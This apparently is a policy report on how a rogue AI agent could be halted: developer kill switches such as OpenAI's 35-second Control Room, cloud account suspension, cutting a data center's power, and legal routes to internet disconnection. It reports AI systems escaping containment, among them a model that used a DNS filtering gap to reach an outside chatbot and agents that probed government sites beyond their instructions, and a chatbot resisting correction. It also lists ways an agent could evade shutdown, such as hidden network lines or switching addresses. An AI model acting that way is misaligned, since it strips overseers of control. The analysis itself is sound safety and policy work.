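Reporting bias affects all of these figures. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm seldom becomes news, so the 80% figure is probably too high for AI failures in general. If OpenAI's staff had ended the test on June 27, the episode might never have entered the database. Deepfakes and misinformation are also more visible than failures inside a company, so the mix of incidents is a poor guide to how common each kind is.

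Few of the recorded incidents bear on a rogue agent. Agentic systems account for 120 of the 1,213 incidents, and only two of the 1,213 involve a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok inserted a political theme into unrelated answers in 2025 and continued despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents and non-agentic ones in 18%, although the models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was. In 82 agentic incidents, the system was not stopped. In 35 of these, people lacked either the authority or the technology to stop it. This implies that in the other 47 someone could have stopped the system but did not, as at OpenAI on June 27.

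## Can developers and cloud companies shut down their own systems?

The company that runs a model can usually stop it faster than anyone else, because it needs only a software command. But it also has to know what is running. After the July incident, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last model of the family involved, even though it controlled every machine it had to search. OpenAI has since paused parts of its work and built a central halt system, which makes it the best-documented case of a developer trying to stop its own models.

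### What a developer can do in minutes

A developer can stop serving a model by configuring the servers that receive customers' requests to reject any request for that model, without finding the individual chips that run it. If only one customer or agent is causing harm, revoking its key or closing its account is enough.

Firms that deploy agents can buy similar controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft says the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent could presumably keep using a password that nobody knows it has.

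An operator can also end a training job quickly, using the scheduling software that assigns chips to jobs. Developers save the partly trained weights at intervals in case a machine fails, so stopping the job loses only the work since the last save.

A developer can also isolate a cluster of machines by cutting its network links to everything outside. Agents in the cluster then can't reach new targets, but they keep running, and responders need a separate connection to see what is happening inside.

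### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which jobs could resume. By August 18, many jobs involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

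The same post announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards. One reason was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that those rules had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused development over safety.

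If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the alert had the highest priority, that was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

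On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also overstepped their instructions on US government websites. Hours later, it said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

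Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company restricts what each model may do, isolates its work from the underlying computer and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This containment makes it easier to stop agents later, because responders know where they are. But the September model was also meant to be offline, so one overlooked service can be enough to defeat the containment.

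### The 35-second halt

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an ID from Control Room when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job may continue. After a halt order, the engine refuses the request. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the engine caches recent permissions and reuses them for a short time to cope with the number of requests.

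OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers keep changing the code of their own jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. If Control Room goes down, the engine refuses every request. This protects against an agent that disables the switch, but it also means one fault can stop a great deal of research.

According to The Insider, a model that monitors frontier training can itself order a halt. This is a step toward OpenAI's goal, reported by Axios, of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If the automatic order works this time, it would also remove the wait for a human that prolonged the September incident.

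CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a halt cuts off the model's output but may leave the research program running. A file transfer that the program had already started could continue. OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many halts were false alarms. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI serves the public from more centralised machines with their own takedown systems.

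Most of the delay now comes before the halt order. OpenAI's August targets allow up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to assess it. A connection running at 10 gigabits a second could move a model with 1 terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. In 35 seconds, it could move about 44 gigabytes, or 4% of the weights.

A halt system doesn't help if the monitoring misses the problem. Anthropic has concentrated more on detection than on automatic shutdown, and its results show that detection is hard. In tests that Axios describes, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

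### What the safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models reach dangerous levels of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They commonly promise to halt deployment or development plans if a dangerous ability appears before safeguards are ready. This differs from promising to withdraw, within a set time, a model that customers already use.

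The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, but OpenAI's top leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

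A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, addresses the company's duties under EU and California law. It deals more directly with models that are already running, because its plan for safety incidents has response teams take "containment actions", according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The 30-minute rule from August is much more specific about when staff must act.

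The other three companies' frameworks have also left timing largely to the company. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft committed to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was more tentative, stating that the company's response might include putting deployment or further development on hold. Anthropic's 2024 policy was clearer about models already in use. The company would withdraw a model and substitute a less capable one if interim safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic has since revised that policy. In August 2026, it argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

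These frameworks best handle cases like OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks. No customer lost anything they already had. OpenAI had made a harder choice earlier in the summer, when it suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use had revealed failures that pre-deployment tests missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

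### What cloud companies can see and suspend

A cloud company knows who pays for an account, which chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It does not normally look inside the customer's programs, and encryption or contract terms may prevent it from doing so. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that ordinary business information can still indicate whether a job is large-scale training or running a trained model, and how much compute it has used. This information would not show whether an agent is paying invoices or breaking into a hospital's network.

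A colocation operator sees even less, mainly electricity use and perhaps the volume of network traffic. In Brown University's scenario of an agent that runs on leased machines and extorts payments, the operator would probably notice nothing until someone outside complained. A cloud company sees much more when it offers the model as a service itself, as Microsoft does with some OpenAI models. It then processes both the requests and the model's answers, and it can withdraw the model from one customer or all customers.

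Cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend a customer's account. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, has long let it do so immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else, but doesn't require it to. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, whose terms are seldom public. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which is also a major customer, so either would have strong reasons to hesitate before cutting it off. Colocation operators usually promise continuous power and owe compensation for interruptions, so cutting power because of a mistaken warning could be expensive.

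Identity checks would make suspension more useful. If responders traced an attack to a rented server, the cloud company could tell them whom to call. The checks would also make it harder for an AI agent to rent machines for itself. But they would not reveal what a customer was running, and a criminal could use a stolen identity, buy through a reseller or choose a provider in a country without such rules.

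In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting proposal in January 2025. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for cloud companies as intermediary regulators that would keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against violators. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' models.

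These proposals focused on customers with enough compute to train a large model. A rogue copy might need only a couple of rented chips, too small an order to attract attention. More recent proposals concern systems already in operation. Perez would require whoever controls each site where an agent can be halted to stay able to stop it, and would give officials emergency authority over infrastructure. A cloud company would then have to be ready to stop an agent even if it could not see for itself why that was needed.

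### Can firms be relied on to act?

The developer has the most precise controls. OpenAI can stop one research job and leave the rest running, which a utility cannot do by cutting the power. OpenAI also knows its own models better than any official does, although its knowledge was incomplete in July.

Commercial pressure may still keep a firm from using those controls. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Firms will sometimes accept delays to research, as these examples show, but withdrawing a popular product is harder because revenue stops at once and customers' work suffers.

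Legal risk can both encourage and discourage shutdowns. People harmed by a system may sue a company that left it running, but a customer may sue a cloud company that suspended its account by mistake. Companies that slow development together also face risk under competition law. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

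A firm that relies on its own judgement may also misread the danger, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the test continue. Outside testing can expose some of these mistakes. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company, which has since fixed some of them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to a report on December 1. As OpenAI presents it, the proposal leaves open how to enforce this and what part governments would play.

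Even a firm that acts promptly can stop only the copies it controls. Control Room works because research requests pass through engines that OpenAI runs, and the company keeps checking its own infrastructure for models running outside the system. A halt order has no effect on a copy running on someone else's machines, so the owner of those machines or their power supplier would have to stop it.

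## Can the authorities cut a data center's electricity?

A utility can disconnect a data center in seconds by opening the circuit breakers on the lines that feed it. But the computers at most sites would keep running on batteries and generators installed for power failures. Officials would also struggle to find a law that lets them order the cut, since their emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing.

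### From the grid to the chip

A large data center takes its power from a high-voltage line, often from more than one. Transformers lower the voltage, and a set of large breakers divides the supply among the computer halls. The power reaches the servers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which monitors the incoming voltage and stores backup energy.

If the voltage sags or disappears, a data center disconnects from the grid within about 20 milliseconds, according to the energy scientist Colin McCormick in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts 2026). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grid, describes the main types of backup power that then take over in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have large uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 megawatts,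 each with a bank of batteries. Others put a small unit in every rack of servers. A third type uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps generating electricity as it slows while a diesel engine starts.

The batteries usually last only minutes, but the generators start and take over in less time than that. The generators also power the cooling, without which the chips would soon overheat and shut down. All of this happens automatically. An agent running in the building would keep working, and responders watching its activity from outside might see no change.

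Some newer AI sites lack backup power. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Atlanta site would not have generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips, because the local grid was reliable enough. Opening the breakers at such a site would stop the chips at once.

### The Virginia events

The closest thing to a full-scale test happened in Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centers. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Repeated automatic attempts to restore the line caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centers, dropped off the grid.

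NERC found that the data centers had switched themselves to backup power and that utility equipment had disconnected none of this demand. Many had controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. The official review doesn't give the number of facilities involved, but an unofficial account on longform.social puts it at about 70.

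It happened again on February 17, 2025, when the area suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Colgan and colleagues argue against relying on a power cut because backup power kept data centers running off the grid in two recent events.

These sites could have reconnected to the grid at any time, so the events don't show how long they could have run without it. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 is better evidence. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites the state's environment department as saying that the data centers the substation served ran on backup power for several days.

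### How long the fuel lasts

A site that uses 100 megawatts, including cooling, would burn about 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour on backup generators, since large generators use roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour at full load. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, expects at least 12 hours of fuel on site, or 84,000 gallons in this case. Many operators keep enough for a day or two. After that the site depends on deliveries, and since a road tanker carries about 9,000 gallons, one would have to arrive about every 77 minutes. Police could stop the tankers at the gate if they had legal grounds.

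In twelve hours, an agent that still has a network connection of 10 gigabits a second could send out 54 copies of a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, though each copy would still need machines to run on. Responders who plan to cut the power would therefore do better to cut the network first.

The fuel also lasts much longer if most of the machines are off. One copy of such a model needs about 13 chips, which might draw 20 kilowatts. A nearly idle 2-megawatt generator burns perhaps 15 gallons an hour, so 84,000 gallons would last about 33 weeks. In practice, somebody would have to move fuel between tanks, and diesel engines run badly at such low loads. But a hostile or compromised operator could certainly make the fuel last longer than 12 hours.

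### Sites that generate their own power

Some data centers have their own gas turbines, either because the grid can't supply them soon enough or because their operators want cheaper or more dependable power. The Colossus data center in Memphis, for example, started up in 2024 partly on turbines. An electric utility can't switch these off, because they are on the customer's side of the connection. Someone has to stop them at the site or cut off the gas supply.

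Shutting off the gas to a data center that runs on gas turbines may work better than cutting grid power to one with diesel generators. Few data centers store much gas, so turbines that burn nothing else would soon stop. The legal difficulty is much the same, though, because the president's emergency powers under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 deal with gas shortages, not dangerous computer programs.

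Most operators of sites with turbines are likely to want a grid connection too. An AI data center's demand can swing so sharply that running one on an isolated supply carries "tremendous technical risk", according to Ben Hertz-Shargel of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid*. Responders trying to cut the power may therefore have to deal with a utility, a gas supplier and a site operator at once.

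### What a sudden drop does to the grid

The grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. When a very large customer suddenly disconnects, the stations briefly produce too much power. The grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz, and the voltage rises because less power flows through the lines. Large enough swings can damage equipment or make other customers and generators disconnect, which makes the disturbance worse.

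The largest such event PJM has experienced began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, and demand across its whole region fell by nearly 4%. Its operators reduced generation and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 the standard allows. The grid had no significant reliability problems. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, identifies the likely cause as the data centers' limited ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during voltage disturbances.

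NERC (2026) had already reported that planning studies failed to predict earlier losses of this kind, and it had issued a Level 3 alert on May 4, only the third in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the problem is urgent because these drops happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

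The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for utilities and grid operators. They include collecting data on each site's backup power, testing new sites before they open, and setting up direct communication with data centers. Recipients had to report back by August 3, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to produce enforceable standards, with the first batch due by December 31, 2026. Minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027.

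This probably doesn't count for much against deliberately cutting off a single ordinary site. McCormick told Roberts that many grids can cope with the loss of 100 megawatts, and that the concern is several data centers disconnecting at once. Grid operators could also get a warning, which they didn't have in July, and reduce generation first. Cutting off a gigawatt campus is riskier, and operators might want to do it in stages, which takes longer. The danger is greatest if officials don't know which building the agent is running in and decide to black out a whole cluster.

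### What the electricity laws allow

Five sets of rules come closest to allowing a power cut. None was written for a computer program that is out of control.

| Rule | Written for | Who has to obey | How fast it works | Does it reach on-site power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Electricity shortages | Grid operators, utilities, owners of generation | Same day to three days in July 2026 | Yes, but to make it run |
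| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Attacks on the grid | NERC, and owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | At once, after a written finding by the president | Perhaps, though this is untested |
| NERC's emergency operations standard | Imbalance between supply and demand | Grid operators and utilities | Minutes | No |
| State disconnection rules | Unpaid bills and unsafe connections | Utilities and their customers | Usually days of notice, but none for a dangerous condition | No |
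| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Electricity shortages | Customers of 75 megawatts or more, with some exceptions | Once the grid operator's emergency steps begin | Yes, but to make it run |

#### The Energy Department's emergency orders

Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary act when demand for electricity rises suddenly or when there is a shortage of electricity or of the equipment to produce and carry it. The secretary may then require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" will best meet the emergency.

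The department used this power on data centers during the heat wave of July 2026. PJM asked for an order on June 27, and the department issued it three days later (Department of Energy, notice of Order No. 202-26-33, 2026). PJM asked for an extension on July 3, and the department granted it the same day. The extension let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators, as a last resort before or while cutting off other customers (Department of Energy, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources*, 2026). Hospitals, emergency services, military sites, water plants and similar facilities were exempt.

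PJM came close to using it. On the evening of July 2, it warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional organisations. PJM never gave the instruction.

The order reduces the power that data centers draw from the grid, which S&P Global accurately calls "curtailing" them, but it also requires them to switch on their generators, so the computers keep running. If responders used the same order against a rogue agent, it would do the opposite of what they wanted.

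A determined energy secretary could try to read the section more broadly, since it also covers emergencies from "other causes" and leaves the choice of remedy largely to the secretary's judgement. But everything the secretary may order has to do with supplying electricity. The statute mentions temporary connections but has no provision for disconnecting a customer because of what the customer does with the power. A data center owner would therefore have a good argument in court, and even if the owner lost, an order about deliveries from the grid would not stop the data center's generators.

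#### Attacks on the grid

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is more promising. If the president finds in writing that there is a "grid security emergency", the energy secretary can order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. One kind of emergency is a malicious act, carried out by electronic communication, that disrupts or is about to disrupt systems that critical parts of the grid depend on. The secretary's orders can bind users of that infrastructure as well as its owners, so the secretary might conceivably order a data center to shut down completely, including its generators.

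The section would fit an agent that was attacking the power system, but not one that was emptying bank accounts or interfering with hospitals. One could also dispute whether an act can be "malicious" if no person intended it, and whether a particular data center counts as a user of critical electric infrastructure.

#### Grid operators and utilities

Grid operators don't need the energy secretary's permission to cut customers off. As the Department of Energy explains in its July order, NERC's mandatory emergency operations standard requires them to have plans for manual load shedding, which means disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the system running. An operator can go straight to the highest alert level without first declaring the lower ones. The people, procedures and switches for a fast disconnection therefore already exist, and operators practise using them. But the justification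 for such a cut is a threat to the grid, and a data center with an escaped agent poses no such threat if its demand for electricity is steady.

State utility commissions decide when a utility may disconnect a particular customer. Their rules mostly protect people who have fallen behind on their bills, so they require notice, commonly several days. They make an exception for danger. Texas, for example, lets a utility disconnect without notice where a "known dangerous condition" exists. The drafters had in mind hazards such as faulty wiring. A utility that used this exception to stop a computer program would be making a novel argument and might have to pay for the customer's losses if the argument failed.

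Many states and cities have adopted a model building code that gives local building officials a similar power. In an emergency, they can authorise cutting a building's electricity to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. In theory, this might be the fastest route, since it needs neither a commission nor a court. But the code is about building safety, so it may not apply when the danger comes from an AI system and the building itself is safe.

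#### Texas's law on large customers

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 because data centers were asking for more power than the state's grid could easily supply. The law applies to customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 cannot start until they have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the grid operator is cutting off customers in an emergency. The grid operator can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their demand.

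This law is the only one of the five that requires data centers to install equipment for cutting off their power, which solves a practical problem the other laws don't address. But like section 202(c), it is triggered by an electricity shortage, and a data center can comply by switching to its own generators. Many smaller data centers also fall below the threshold, including some easily big enough to run a dangerous model.

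### Does the Brown University conclusion hold?

Colgan and colleagues believe no official could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. They identify five failure modes that could defeat an order, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) traces the legal problem to an assumption in grid law that nothing happening inside one customer's building would harm people thousands of miles away and need an immediate response.

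The statutes largely support this. Officials who can act within minutes may do so only to protect the grid, and the energy secretary's main emergency power is for supplying electricity. Section 215A is the most likely exception. In the paper's scenario, the agent has broken into utilities as well as hospitals, so a president willing to act could claim that an attack on the grid was imminent. This would be quick and might survive a challenge, but it would be much harder to justify if the agent had not attacked the power system.

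The conclusion also concerns what officials can compel. A data center operator that wants the power off doesn't need a statute. It can shut down its own generators and ask the utility to open the breakers, and the whole process might take minutes. The law matters only when the operator can't or won't do this. The realistic route is then a court order, which may come too late.

Better laws would not solve the problem of locating the agent. A utility can measure how much electricity a building uses, but it cannot tell from that what the building's computers are doing. In a colocation data center, one power connection may serve dozens of firms, and the utility cannot cut off only one of them.

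### Making a power cutoff workable

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. In practice, a shutdown mainly requires a condition that data centers must accept to connect to the grid, a switch that also cuts on-site power, and regular tests.

**Shutdown as a condition of connection.** Regulators have most influence over a data center before it opens, when it needs a grid connection and may have waited years for one. They could require each large site to be able to shut down completely on a lawful order, and to keep someone on duty who can do it. Texas already makes new sites install curtailment equipment. FERC has also told six grid operators to justify or reform the way they connect large customers, including options for those willing to be cut off at times. In Power Magazine's *3 GW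 Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer writing in a personal capacity, calls agreeing to such cutoffs the fastest way to get power. Regulators could make the ability to shut down completely a condition of these connections too.

The industry would resist any rule that covered its backup power. Hertz-Shargel told Microgrid Knowledge that some grid operators' plans for shortages already imply that data centers could lose even their own generation, which he thought could be a deal breaker. Companies might respond by building sites with no grid connection, which a condition of connection would not cover. Owners of existing sites would object to the cost of rebuilding their electrical systems. Savalia warns that some of the much milder changes needed for ride-through will take years.

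A manual switch can stop the chips only if it cuts them off from every source of power, including the batteries. Some data centers already have such a switch. The US electrical code provides for an emergency disconnect in computer rooms, mainly so that firefighters can work safely. Many operators dislike these switches and design their buildings to avoid needing them, because one accidental press can shut down the whole room.

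An AI system can't remotely disable a manual switch that has no network connection, but someone has to be on site and willing to use it. A remote switch is faster and works at an unstaffed site, but it gives hackers a way to shut down a data center that hospitals or banks rely on. The manual switch looks like the better choice for a rare emergency, particularly since large data centers have staff on site around the clock.

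**Tests and drills.** A full shutdown test is least disruptive before a site has any customers. NERC already recommends that utilities check the breakers of new data centers at that stage and, where possible, test them at both full load and no load. Disconnecting every power source at once would be a modest addition to these tests.

Repeating the test later costs more. If each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 100-megawatt site has about 67,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, stopping them all loses about $130,000 worth of computing an hour, not counting the work of restarting them or any equipment that fails. Operators could reduce the loss by testing one hall at a time. The power also has to come back gradually, because suddenly reconnecting a large load can disturb the grid as much as disconnecting it.

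An official, a grid operator and a data center's staff could rehearse an order to cut the power at almost no cost, and see how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to open a breaker. NERC wants grid operators to have direct lines to data centers for ordinary emergencies, and the same lines would work for a shutoff order. It also plans to register data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which would give officials a list of sites and people to call. But a 20-megawatt site has room for some 13,000 chips, about a thousand times as many as one copy of a large model needs, so an AI agent could run in a smaller data center that isn't on the list.

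## Can an AI system be disconnected from the internet?

A data center's operator can disconnect it from the internet in minutes if the operator knows every line out of the building. The machines stay on, which preserves their logs, but an AI agent inside also keeps running and can use any line that responders missed. No US law was written specifically to let officials order such a disconnection. Once a system has spread around the world, no existing technical measure is likely to isolate it.

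### The lines out of one building

A large data center usually has fiber-optic cables entering at two or more separate points, so that damage at one point doesn't take it offline. Several kinds of firm operate the connections. Transit providers sell access to the rest of the internet, and internet exchanges let networks pass traffic directly to each other. Large cloud companies also run private fiber between their own sites, and traffic on those lines never crosses the public internet.

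In a colocation data center, most network lines meet in one room, where staff run a cable from each tenant's machines to the carrier the tenant has chosen. In Brown University's scenario, an agent running on leased machines extorts payments. Staff could unplug the tenant firm's cables and leave the other tenants online. A carrier could also remotely switch off its own line to the firm, but if the firm used three carriers, all three would have to act.

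The firm may have other connections to the internet. Engineers often install a separate management line, sometimes through a mobile-phone modem, to repair equipment when the main network fails. A tenant might also have a satellite dish, or a private cable to another tenant who is still online.

How much a missed line matters depends on what the agent is doing. A mobile link running at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours to send 1 terabyte of weights. But an instruction to make a payment, or to start a program on another machine, takes only a few kilobytes. An agent can therefore keep doing harm over one slow line, even if it can't copy itself quickly.

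### Addresses, domains and buildings

Responders who can't get into the building, or don't know which one it is, can try to block the system's traffic elsewhere.

| Measure | Who can do it | What it stops | How a system could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an internet address | Any network operator, on its own network | Traffic to and from that address across that network | Use another address, or relay traffic through another machine |
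| Revoking a domain name | The registrar that sold the name, or the registry that runs its ending, such as .com | New lookups of the name anywhere, once saved copies expire | Use the numerical address or a different name |
| Severing a building | The building's operator, or all its carriers together | All traffic in and out | Use a line nobody knew about, or a copy elsewhere |

Blocking an address is quick and can easily be reversed, but cloud customers often share addresses, so a block may also cut off firms that have done nothing wrong. Revoking a domain takes effect worldwide and requires only one company to act. It does little to an agent that only sends requests out, because such an agent needs no domain of its own. It works best against many scattered machines that have to look up the same domain to get their instructions.

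### The president's wartime power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the federal law that comes closest to granting a power to disconnect. It appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code as section 606, "War Powers of President", and has different rules for wire and radio.

The president may close any "facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. This power ends six months after the war or threat does. The law also lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that the president cannot veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes it doubtful that such a resolution would be binding. For radio, a public disaster or "other national emergency" is enough, and the president decides how long the measures last.

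This division is poorly suited to stopping a rogue agent. Data centers depend on fiber, which almost certainly counts as wire, and it would be hard to describe an agent that had escaped from an American company's test as a threat of war. The radio power would fit the emergency better, but it covers mobile and satellite links, which most data centers use only as backups.

A determined president might still use the wire power. The act does not define "war", and courts have been reluctant to question a president's judgement about whether one exists. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* cites a 1919 case in which the Supreme Court treated a possible abuse of the wartime power over telephone lines as beyond judicial review. A proclamation would be easier to defend if a foreign government had launched the AI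 agent or if the agent was attacking military systems.

The penalties are weak for a modern company. A firm that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, or $20,000 if it intended to harm the United States or help another country, although individuals can go to prison. The section requires compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not expressly when it closes one. It also protects carriers from liability for obeying wartime orders to give some messages priority, but not for obeying an order to shut down. A carrier's lawyers might therefore want time to consider the legal risk of a shutdown order.

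### Has a president ever used it?

President Wilson took control of the US telegraph and telephone systems in 1918 under a wartime resolution. The companies' managers and staff continued to run the systems under the Postmaster General. That authority had lapsed by the time the United States entered the Second World War, when the president had emergency power over radio but not over telegraph and telephone lines.

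The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) explains why Congress extended the president's powers over radio to wire communications. Messages often travelled partly by wire and partly by radio, so controlling only one would be ineffective. The government also could not negotiate with each of several thousand independent telephone companies in an emergency. The committee expected the president to act in particular cases, not to take over the whole system. Congress passed the change in January 1942.

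President Roosevelt invoked these powers during World War II, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) states that no president ever has. A December 1941 order let a communications board decide which radio stations the government could use, control or close, and by March 1942 the Navy was taking over coastal stations, according to the Heinl Report (1942), a trade newsletter. That month, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9089* (1942) set rules for using, controlling and closing wire facilities as well. President Truman revoked both orders in 1947. No president is known to have used these powers on the internet.

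### The "internet kill switch" dispute

In 2010, critics accused Senator Joseph Lieberman and his colleagues of trying to give the president a kill switch for the internet through a cybersecurity bill. According to a statement from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Lieberman chaired, he replied that section 706 arguably gave the president that power already, and that the bill would offer "a scalpel" in place of a sledgehammer.

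The committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), concludes that the president can shut down a network, but that it is unclear whether the president can order something milder, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic. The same problem would arise with an AI system, and shutting down a network would do more collateral damage than a milder order. It is also unclear whether the president can give orders to companies outside the communications industry. An AI developer, or a data center that merely uses the network, might therefore argue that the section does not apply to it.

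The bill would have allowed emergency measures only during an actual or imminent attack on critical infrastructure, and required them to be the least disruptive that would work. The measures would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended them, and Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The trade association CCIA objected that the bill left the president's existing power untouched. A revised version in February 2011 stated that neither it nor section 706 allowed anyone to shut down the internet (Congressional Record, 2011). Neither version became law.

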